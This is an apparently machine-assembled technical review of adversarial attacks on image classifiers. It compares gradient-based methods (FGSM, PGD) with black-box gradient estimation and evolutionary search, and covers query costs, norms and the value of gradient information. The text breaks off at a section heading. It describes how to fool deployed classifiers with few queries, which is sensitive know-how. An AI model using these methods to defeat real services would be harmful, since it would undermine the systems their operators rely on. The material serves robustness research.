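# Gradient-Free and Gradient-Based Optimisation for Adversarial Attacks: Efficiency and the Role of Gradient Information

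## What problem does an attacker solve, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change. Most attacks use optimisation. The attacker chooses a measure of the model's error and adjusts the input to increase it. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, a list of how fast the error changes with each input value, and use it to find the best small adjustment. An attacker without the weights has to work from the model's outputs, either by estimating the gradient from many trials or by trying changes and keeping those that increase the error.

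In the best-known example, from image classification, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The pattern changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels. The original and altered photographs look the same to a person. The pattern shifted each input value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

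In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by inserting innocuous words. Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated gradient-based attacks on non-linear classifiers in 2012 and 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon used gradients to fool deep image classifiers. In 2017 Chen and colleagues published ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an attack that estimates the gradient from a model's output scores alone.

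### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label and $h$ the model. The attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(h(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

*Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) and *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) both start from essentially this formula. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, so the allowed inputs form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. Real images store these values as whole numbers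 from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) handles this restriction by solving the continuous problem and then rounding.

The dimension $d$ is the number of input values the attacker can change. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so $d = 3{,}072$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has $d = 150{,}528$.

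An attacker maximises instead of testing the model on many random perturbations because random testing can miss rare failures, whereas an optimiser searches for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so the tester will most likely conclude that the system never fails.

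An attack may not find the maximum loss inside the ball, because computing it exactly is usually intractable for a neural network. The attack returns some point in the ball, and the loss there is only a lower bound on the maximum. A successful attack therefore proves that the model is vulnerable at that input. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because the optimiser may have been poor, and much of the argument over gradients is about how to tell whether a failure is due to a robust model or a poor optimiser.

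An attacker can also look for the smallest change that causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, separates these minimum-norm attacks from fixed-budget attacks, which do the most damage they can within a given $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually score fixed-budget attacks by the share of inputs on which they succeed and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbation, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

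### Losses, norms and targets

A classifier typically computes one raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y .$$

The loss is about 0.11 at $p_y = 0.9$ and about 2.3 at $p_y = 0.1$. An attacker who raises the loss lowers the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

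The margin loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$M(x') = z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k .$$

The attacker minimises $M$, or equivalently maximises $-M$. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that a negative margin means the model no longer predicts the original label, so the sign of $M$ shows whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, because it is the same for any correct class with probability 0.4, whether the highest other class has 0.3 and the model is right or has 0.5 and the model is wrong. An attacker who sees probabilities but not logits can replace $z$ with $p$ without changing the sign of the margin.

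The choice of objective affects both how often an attack succeeds and how large a perturbation it needs. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives in a minimum-norm attack on handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. In one version of their set-up, the margin on logits succeeded every time with a mean perturbation of 3.47 (in the Euclidean norm defined below). Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed 4.35, and the margin on probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Carlini and Wagner attributed the weakness of cross-entropy, and of another objective built on probabilities, to scale. Along the line from the original image to an adversarial one, the target logit rises almost linearly, while the probability stays nearly flat at first and then rises sharply. No single weighting of loss against distance suits both stretches. Their attack was white-box,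 but an attacker who sees only probabilities also has to start on the flat stretch.

The norm fixes what "slightly" means. For a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, three norms dominate the literature:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_0$ is the number of values that changed, whatever the size of the change.

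If an attacker shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common $L_\infty$ budget, the perturbation has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.031 and an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74. Its $L_0$ norm is 3,072 if each colour channel is counted separately, as in an earlier $L_0$ attack, or 1,024 if a pixel is counted once when any of its three channels changes, as Carlini and Wagner do. Results under different norms, or under different conventions for the same norm, therefore apply to different problems.

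None of these norms measures human perception well, and for some tasks the size of the change doesn't matter. Someone disguising malware can change any amount of the file as long as the program still works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited for such reasons. They still defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. However, robustness in this setting does not guarantee robustness under those conditions.

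The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the model must output one particular wrong label $t$. The attacker then minimises either the cross-entropy for $t$ or the targeted margin $\max_{k \ne t} z_k - z_t$, which *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) writes in terms of output scores. Targeted attacks are much harder. Using the logit margin on digits, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean $L_2$ perturbation of 1.94 when they could choose the easiest wrong label for each image and 6.03 when they had to use the hardest. An untargeted attack corresponds roughly to the first case, so we can infer little about targeted attacks from a query count measured in an untargeted test.

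### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. They can run the model forwards to get an output, then use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every input value. For one CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 derivatives.

Under black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, for instance because a company runs the model on its own servers. (Roith and colleagues prefer the terms open-box and closed-box.) Each submission is a query. With score-based access, a query returns class probabilities or similar scores. On CIFAR-10 these are ten numbers, nine of them independent, which the attacker usually reduces to a single loss value. With decision-based access, a query returns only the predicted label.

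Suppose a model gives an image a 0.90 probability of "panda", and a small change lowers it to 0.86. A score-based attacker can tell that the change helped. A decision-based attacker sees the label "panda" both times and learns almost nothing, because the label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start with a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong, then shrink the alteration while keeping the label wrong. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where decision-based attacks need thousands.

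Many real services fall between the two levels. With top-$k$ access, the service returns scores for only its few most likely labels. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) consider this the most likely situation for attacks on deployed classifiers, yet they found only one published attack designed for it. Most of the evidence on score-based attacks is for attackers who see the full list of scores, so it overstates what an attacker can do with top-$k$ access.

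An attacker may also be unable to query the target before the real attempt. The attacker must then rely on a transfer attack, computing an adversarial example on a model they own, called a surrogate, and hoping that the example also fools the target.

### Three families of method

Gradient-based attacks backpropagate through the target model itself. The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient step, and projected gradient descent takes many, projecting the perturbation back into the allowed ball whenever a step takes it outside.

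Gradient-estimating attacks follow the same plan with an approximate gradient that the attacker builds from outputs. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a widely used estimator, here with $L(x)$ short for the attacker's loss at input $x$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

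The attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_i$, moves a small distance $\mu$ along each one and records how much the loss changes. It then estimates the gradient by averaging the directions, each weighted by its measured slope. A direction that lowers the loss has a negative weight, so it shifts the estimate the opposite way.

Search-based attacks use query results to choose between candidates, without estimating a gradient. In the simplest version, the attacker proposes one random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Evolutionary search does this with a population of candidates. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from random perturbations of one image and scores each by how strongly the model's output favours the target label. It creates the next generation by mixing the values of pairs of candidates and adding random mutations.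 Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, and the best candidate always survives.

Papers use "gradient-free" inconsistently. Alzantot and colleagues use it only for search-based methods, which they distinguish from "gradient-estimation" methods, and Suya and colleagues do the same. Carlini and colleagues use it more broadly, to include ZOO and NES (natural evolution strategies), which both estimate gradients. The broad sense is more useful for asking how much gradients help an attacker, because it depends on whether the attacker backpropagated through the target. "Zeroth-order" is also ambiguous, since Fu and colleagues apply it to both gradient estimation and random search.

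Some methods also have features of both families. NES comes from the literature on evolution strategies, but its update is a gradient estimate from random samples. SignHunter works only with the sign of each gradient component, flipping blocks of signs and keeping a flip whenever the objective improves. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) groups SignHunter with the estimators, although its accept-or-reject rule closely resembles search.

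### Units of cost

An iteration is one update of the optimiser. A query is one evaluation of the target on one input, which takes one forward pass through the network. A backward pass is the extra computation that produces the gradient, and only a white-box attacker can run one.

Iterations are the easiest of these to count but the worst basis for comparison. If an evolutionary search with a population of 500 and a gradient attack each run for 100 iterations, the search uses 50,000 queries, while the gradient attack uses 100 forward and 100 backward passes. A plot with iterations on the horizontal axis would make these look like the same amount of work.

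| Method | Cost of one iteration | Cost of 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 100 forward and 100 backward passes |
| Random search, one proposal at a time | 1 query | 100 queries |
| Evolutionary search, population of 500 | 500 queries | 50,000 queries |
| Gradient estimate, two queries per input value, $d = 3{,}072$ | 6,144 queries | 614,400 queries |
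| Gradient estimate, two queries per input value, $d = 150{,}528$ | 301,056 queries | 30,105,600 queries |

The last two rows follow the calculation by Alzantot and colleagues that a full ZOO estimate on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries per step. ZOO avoids this by updating randomly chosen input values, using two queries per step. Each iteration then makes very little progress, so the iteration count is misleading in the opposite direction.

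Javeri and colleagues equate queries with optimisation steps in their convergence analysis, although the estimator they use needs $q + 1$ evaluations per step. Cinà and colleagues found that capping iterations does not make comparisons among gradient-based attacks fair, because some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings as they run. Their benchmark therefore caps the total number of forward and backward passes. They call both kinds of pass "queries", so their counts are not directly comparable with those in black-box papers, where a query is a forward pass only.

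The unit that matters depends on where the model runs. Against a remote service, queries are scarce because the provider may charge for them, limit their rate or notice an unusual number. On the attacker's own hardware, the limit is computing time, and a population of 500 can go through the network as one batch. Suya and colleagues compared transfer attacks, where all the optimisation happens locally, by running time instead of iterations. The faster attacks could fit in more steps, and some reached notably higher success rates.

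## What does the gradient add to the search direction?

Close to the original input, a smooth loss behaves almost like a linear function. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at $x$, with one entry $g_i$ for each input value. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i .$$

The sum is the first-order gain, the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts. The best small perturbation makes this sum as large as the budget allows.

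### The best step within the budget

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then equals $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

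The attacker changes every value by the full $\varepsilon$, however weakly the loss depends on it, and so needs only the sign of each gradient component to choose the step.

Under an $L_2$ budget, the values share one total length, and a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gain by $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and the perturbation reaches this bound only if it points along the gradient:

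$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

For three input values with gradient $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best $L_\infty$ step is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, with a gain of 0.45. The best $L_2$ step is about $(0.094, -0.031, 0.016)$, with a gain of 0.32, and it mostly changes the first value.

Both results are special cases of a rule that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. In an $L_p$ ball, the best first-order gain is $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For example, when $p = 1$, the attacker changes only the most sensitive value, by the full $\varepsilon$.

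### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the $L_\infty$ formula once:

1. Run the model on $x$ and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to obtain $g$.
3. Replace each entry of $g$ by its sign and multiply by $\varepsilon$.
4. Add the result to $x$ and clip any value that has left its legal range.

For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed increasing function, this step is exactly the worst perturbation in the $L_\infty$ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A nonlinear maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the examples they made from the ten-digit MNIST test set with the same $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the range from black to white,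 about eight times the 8/255 now common for colour photographs, so these error rates do not show how well one step works under tighter limits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) In its $L_\infty$ form the update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^{(t)})) \big),$$

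where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects a point back to the nearest allowed one. One run goes as follows:

1. Start at $x$, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move by $\alpha$ in the best first-order direction for the chosen norm, which is the sign vector for $L_\infty$ and the normalised gradient for $L_2$.
4. Project. For $L_\infty$, clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For $L_2$, shrink the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.
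5. Return to step 2 until the budget of iterations runs out.

Suppose a pixel has value 100, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the scale from 0 to 255. If it starts at 103 and its gradient entry stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, where the projection stops it. If the entry then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM can't make that correction because it computes the gradient only once.

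### A random direction of the same size

Comparing the gradient step with a perturbation of the same size in a random direction shows how much the gradient helps. In the $L_2$ case, the gain from a random unit vector $u$ is $\varepsilon \sum_i g_i u_i$. The average gain is zero, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely and have opposite gains. The squares of the $d$ components of $u$ add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$, as does the square of the component of $u$ along $g$. The standard deviation of the gain is therefore $\varepsilon \|g\|_2 / \sqrt{d}$, which is smaller than the gradient's gain by a factor of exactly $\sqrt{d}$.

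In the $L_\infty$ case, the natural comparison is a step that changes every value by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign. Its average gain is again zero, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, while the gradient step gains $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. The gradient's advantage is now the ratio $\|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2$, which depends on how the gradient is spread over the input. If all entries have the same size, the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$. If they are normally distributed around zero, it is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$. If one entry dominates, it falls towards 1, because the attacker then only has to guess one sign.

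| | CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$ | ImageNet, $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in $L_2$ | 55 | 388 |
| Advantage in $L_\infty$, entries of equal size | 55 | 388 |
| Advantage in $L_\infty$, bell-curve entries | 44 | 310 |

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.9, every gradient entry of the cross-entropy loss has size 0.02, and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. If the linear approximation held over the whole step, the sign step would add 1.93 to the loss and lower the probability to about 0.13. A typical random step would raise or lower the loss by 0.035, leaving the probability at 0.87 or 0.93.

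An attacker is also very unlikely to find a good direction by chance. For $d = 3{,}072$, a standard bound on the area of a spherical cap implies that fewer than one in four million random directions achieve at least a tenth of the gradient's $L_2$ gain.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that in a gradient step every input value contributes a small increase, while in a random step about half the contributions are negative and offset the rest. The gap widens with the size of the input. In their example, a single neuron has $d$ inputs and weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in standard initialisation. The gradient-sign step changes its output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, whereas random signs change it by about $\varepsilon$, however large $d$ is. They prove that the gradient's $L_1$ norm also grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for many standard network architectures at initialisation. In their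 experiments, this growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

The same factor of $\sqrt{d}$ appears in how much noise a classifier tolerates. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. If an attacker searches for the smallest perturbation within a random subspace of dimension $m$, their theory predicts that it will be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum over the full space.

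They tested the prediction on four networks, using subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. On average, the measured perturbations were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size, which confirms the scaling for predicted factors up to 10. For a single random direction on ImageNet, where the predicted factor is nearly 400, they give an example image but no comparable measurements.

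Goodfellow and colleagues found indirect evidence that random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. When they trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of size $\varepsilon$ added to each pixel, FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% of images, barely less than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on both adversarial and ordinary examples, known as adversarial training, cut the rate to 17.9%.

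### Why the whole gradient is cheap

A direction 55 or 388 times better than a random one would not be worth finding if it took thousands of loss evaluations. The obvious way to compute a gradient, which is to change each input value slightly in turn and re-evaluate the loss, takes $d + 1$ evaluations, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. Backpropagation, known more generally as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, avoids these repeated evaluations.

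*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values $\ln 2 = 0.693$, $2 \times 5 = 10$ and $\sin 5 = -0.959$, which give $y = 11.652$. The backward pass starts from the output and finds both derivatives in one sweep. Raising the logarithm or the product by a small amount raises $y by the same amount, and raising the sine lowers it by that amount. The first input appears in the logarithm, whose derivative is $1/x_1 = 0.5$, and in the product, whose derivative is $x_2 = 5$, so $\partial y/\partial x_1 = 5.5$. The second appears in the product and the sine, so $\partial y/\partial x_2 = 2 - \cos 5 \approx 1.716$.

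The saving comes from reusing work that the derivatives share. Multiplying 3,072 numbers together takes 3,071 multiplications. The derivative with respect to each number is the product of all the others, and computing these products separately would take about 9.4 million multiplications. Using running products from the left and from the right reduces this to about 9,200. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) discuss the general form of this example in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* and note that reverse mode finds such a shortcut automatically.

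By the cheap gradient principle, if a program of elementary operations computes a function, then computing all $d$ of its partial derivatives takes at most a constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, and the constant does not depend on $d$. For polynomials built from additions and multiplications, the constant is 5 in the version of the Baur–Strassen theorem that Blondel and Roulet (2024) give in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*. Baur and Strassen's own paper has a constant of 3, but Gasnikov and colleagues explain that this count leaves out additions and multiplications by constants. For general programs, Baydin and colleagues give a bound of 6 and a typical factor of 2 to 3. When they timed a thermodynamic function of 50 variables, the gradient took 1.96 times as long as the function by reverse mode and 28.6 times as long by finite differences.

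The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so memory use grows with the length of the computation. Checkpointing reduces it by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest. By Blondel and Roulet's formulas, full storage for a chain of 64 layers keeps 64 layer inputs and takes 63 layer evaluations, while a scheme that repeatedly halves the chain keeps about 6 inputs but takes 192 evaluations. An attack on one image at a time seldom needs checkpointing, but attacking a large model in big batches may.

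Second derivatives take much more computation than the gradient. The matrix of second derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, and Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that computing it the standard way takes about $d$ times as much computation as evaluating the function. An attacker can still get the product of this matrix with one chosen vector in a few evaluations, which gives some information about curvature. For most attacks, though, the gradient is the most detailed local information available with little computation.

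Computing a gradient takes little computation only if the attacker can backpropagate through the model. On a quantum classifier, even an attacker who knows every parameter has to estimate each derivative from repeated noisy measurements. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks in *When cheap gradients fail*, with inputs of up to 784 values. The computation needed for a gradient, measured in forward evaluations, grew roughly as the cube of $d$, whereas for a comparable classical network it stayed near 5. At these sizes, an attacker could simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer and backpropagate through the simulation, so the extra computation would protect only quantum models too large to simulate.

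### How much of the gradient does an attacker need?

Since the $L_\infty$ step uses only signs, we can ask how many of them have to be right. Each correct sign adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$ to the gain and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. If all entries have the same size and a fraction $p$ of the signs are correct, the gain is

$$\varepsilon \|g\|_1 \, \big( p - (1 - p) \big) = (2p - 1)\, \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

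With 90% of the signs correct, the attacker keeps 80% of the gain. This falls to half the gain with 75% correct and a fifth with 60%. Random guessing gets 50% of the signs correct on average, which leaves no gain.

The formula gives the $\sqrt{d}$ factor again. If an attacker guesses 3,072 signs by coin flip, the share of correct signs typically differs from one half by 0.9 percentage points. A lucky guess therefore has about 50.9% of the signs right and keeps 1.8% of the gain, which is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who could get 60% of the signs right would have 11 times the gain of that guess on CIFAR-10 and 78 times the gain of the corresponding guess on ImageNet, so a small amount of reliable information about the signs helps more when $d$ is large.

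In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how many correct gradient signs an attack needs, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. They kept the true gradient's sign for a chosen share of the entries, set the remaining signs at random, and took a single FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. When they kept a randomly chosen 20% of the signs, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

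It would be a mistake to conclude that an attack works with 80% of the signs wrong. Random guessing gets about half of the remaining 80% right, so about 60% of all signs were correct. Because the experimenters chose the 20% at random, the expected gain was a fifth of the full gain whatever the sizes of the entries. So for most of these images, a fifth of the first-order gain was enough. (The figure counts every image misclassified after the step, which may include some that the classifier already got wrong.)

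The gain is larger if the attacker knows the signs of the largest gradient entries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeats the experiment with classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, keeping the correct signs for the largest 30% of entries. About 70% of the images were misclassified on each dataset. The paper also reports that the sizes of gradient entries cluster, which makes the equal-size formula a reasonable guide.

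These results reflect how fragile the classifiers are as well as how redundant the gradient is. If a fifth of the gain fools a model, the full step was far larger than necessary. A model trained to resist attacks leaves less room for error, and a targeted attack must change the output more, so both cases should require more correct signs. Even so, the experiments explain why attackers who can only query a model still estimate its gradient, since a rough estimate of the direction may be enough.

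### Why several steps beat one

The linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. The loss after moving a distance $t$ along the step direction is roughly $L(x) + at - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, where $a$ is the initial slope and $b$ measures how quickly the slope falls. Doubling the distance doubles the first-order gain but quadruples the amount curvature subtracts from it. At $t = a/b$, curvature has cancelled half of the predicted gain. Moving further lowers the loss, which returns to its starting value at $t = 2a/b$.

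With many input values, the gradient also changes direction as the attacker moves. If it stayed constant, PGD would push each value in the same direction until it reached the edge of its range, and would finish at the same point FGSM reaches in one step. Any advantage of PGD over FGSM therefore comes from these changes in the gradient.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured that advantage on networks they trained against PGD. The third column below gives the number of gradient computations per image.

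| Dataset and budget | Attack | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the first gradient accounts for three-quarters of the drop in accuracy from 20 steps. On MNIST, where the budget is much larger relative to the pixel range, it accounts for about a third of the drop from 2,000 gradients. Testing with one step can also be far more misleading than it is in either row. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

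For small perturbation budgets, one gradient step often does nearly as well as many. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial examples, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice. As the budget grew, however, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations became less correlated with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

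An attacker can check how quickly the gradient changes direction by computing the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records it at every PGD step and treats negative values as a sign that the attack is oscillating. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, compares only the first two gradients and uses their agreement to judge whether one step can replace several. Ilyas and colleagues measured a typical similarity of about 0.9 between neighbouring steps of an attack on ImageNet. At that similarity, a short $L_2$ step along the previous gradient would keep about 90% of the available first-order gain, but the errors build up if the attacker never updates the direction.

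PGD recomputes the gradient but can still stop at a local maximum and miss the highest loss in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima with very similar losses, and the directions from the image to these maxima were typically almost perpendicular to one another. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, although they accepted that isolated ones might exist. The gradient is therefore useful even though it does not lead to a unique solution. These conclusions assume that the gradient carries information about the nearby loss, which is not the case under gradient masking.

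The result also depends on the step size $\alpha$. A sign step moves every value by $\alpha$ even where the gradient is almost zero, so with a fixed $\alpha$ the attack can jump back and forth across a maximum without settling on it. If $\alpha$ is very small, the attack may run out of iterations before it gets far enough. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD evaluation may need a limit of thousands of iterations. Auto-PGD, a PGD variant (Croce and Hein, 2020), adjusts the step size according to progress and returns to the best point so far whenever it reduces the step.

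Better use of the gradient can also save iterations. In *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tied each pixel's change to the corresponding gradient entry and optimised only the scaling. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, their method averaged 28 iterations and an $L_2$ perturbation of 0.86, compared with 109 iterations and 2.46 for one configuration of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues ran that attack for far fewer iterations than its designers did, which probably exaggerates the difference. Both methods backpropagate through the target model, so the comparison shows a gain from using gradients differently, not from having access to them.

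## Why does evolutionary search need so many more steps?

Evolutionary search makes random changes to a candidate and keeps the ones that score better. When $d$ is large, almost every random change is poor, and each trial gives the attacker very little information about better changes. In the formulas below, $f$ is the objective the attacker minimises, such as the margin $M$ or the negative loss.

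### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The oldest evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg proposed in 1973, has one current point $m$ and tests one new candidate at a time, hence "(1+1)". Each iteration takes one query:

1. Sample. Draw a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal values and form the candidate $x = m + \sigma z$, where $\sigma$ is the step size.
2. Compare. Query the model at $x$ and compare $f(x)$ with the stored value $f(m)$.
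3. Keep. If $f(x) \le f(m)$, the candidate becomes the current point. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Adapt. After a success, multiply $\sigma$ by a factor $a > 1$. After a failure, divide $\sigma$ by $a^{1/4}$.

In an attack, the candidate must also stay inside the perturbation budget, so the attacker clips or projects it before the query.

One success and four failures leave $\sigma$ unchanged, so the step size settles where about one candidate in five succeeds. With $a = 1.5$, a success lengthens the next step by 50% and a failure shortens it by about 10%. If more than a fifth of the candidates succeed, the steps grow until success becomes rarer.

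The strategy compares two values of $f$ but ignores the size of the difference. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* that any increasing transformation of $f$ therefore leaves the run unchanged. An attacker who minimises the probability of the correct class takes the same steps as one who minimises its logarithm, provided the model reports enough decimal places, whereas in a gradient attack the choice between the two matters a good deal. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* attributes the robustness of evolution strategies to their reliance on ranks and studies how much this reliance slows convergence.

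### Why the steps have to be small

Suppose $f$ is the squared distance to an optimum, the current point is at distance $R$ from it, and the attacker takes a step of length $r$. By the law of cosines, the step brings the candidate closer to the optimum only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction to the optimum is greater than $r/(2R)$. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the magnitude of this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. Almost all of the step is therefore perpendicular to the direction to the optimum, and the perpendicular part moves the candidate further away.

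For $d = 3{,}072$, a step of 1% of the distance to the optimum succeeds 39% of the time, and a step of 3% succeeds 20% of the time. A step of 10% succeeds about once in 360 tries, and a step of 20% about once in 70 million. Here the gradient points straight at the optimum, so an attacker using it could cover the whole distance in one step.

Very short steps succeed almost half the time but barely change the distance. The best compromise for this $f$ is a step of about 2% of the distance, which succeeds 27% of the time. With steps of this size, the logarithm of the distance decreases by about $0.2/d$ per query on average. The steps must shrink in proportion to the distance as the search approaches the optimum, so the strategy has to keep adapting $\sigma$.

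### A rate of about 1/d

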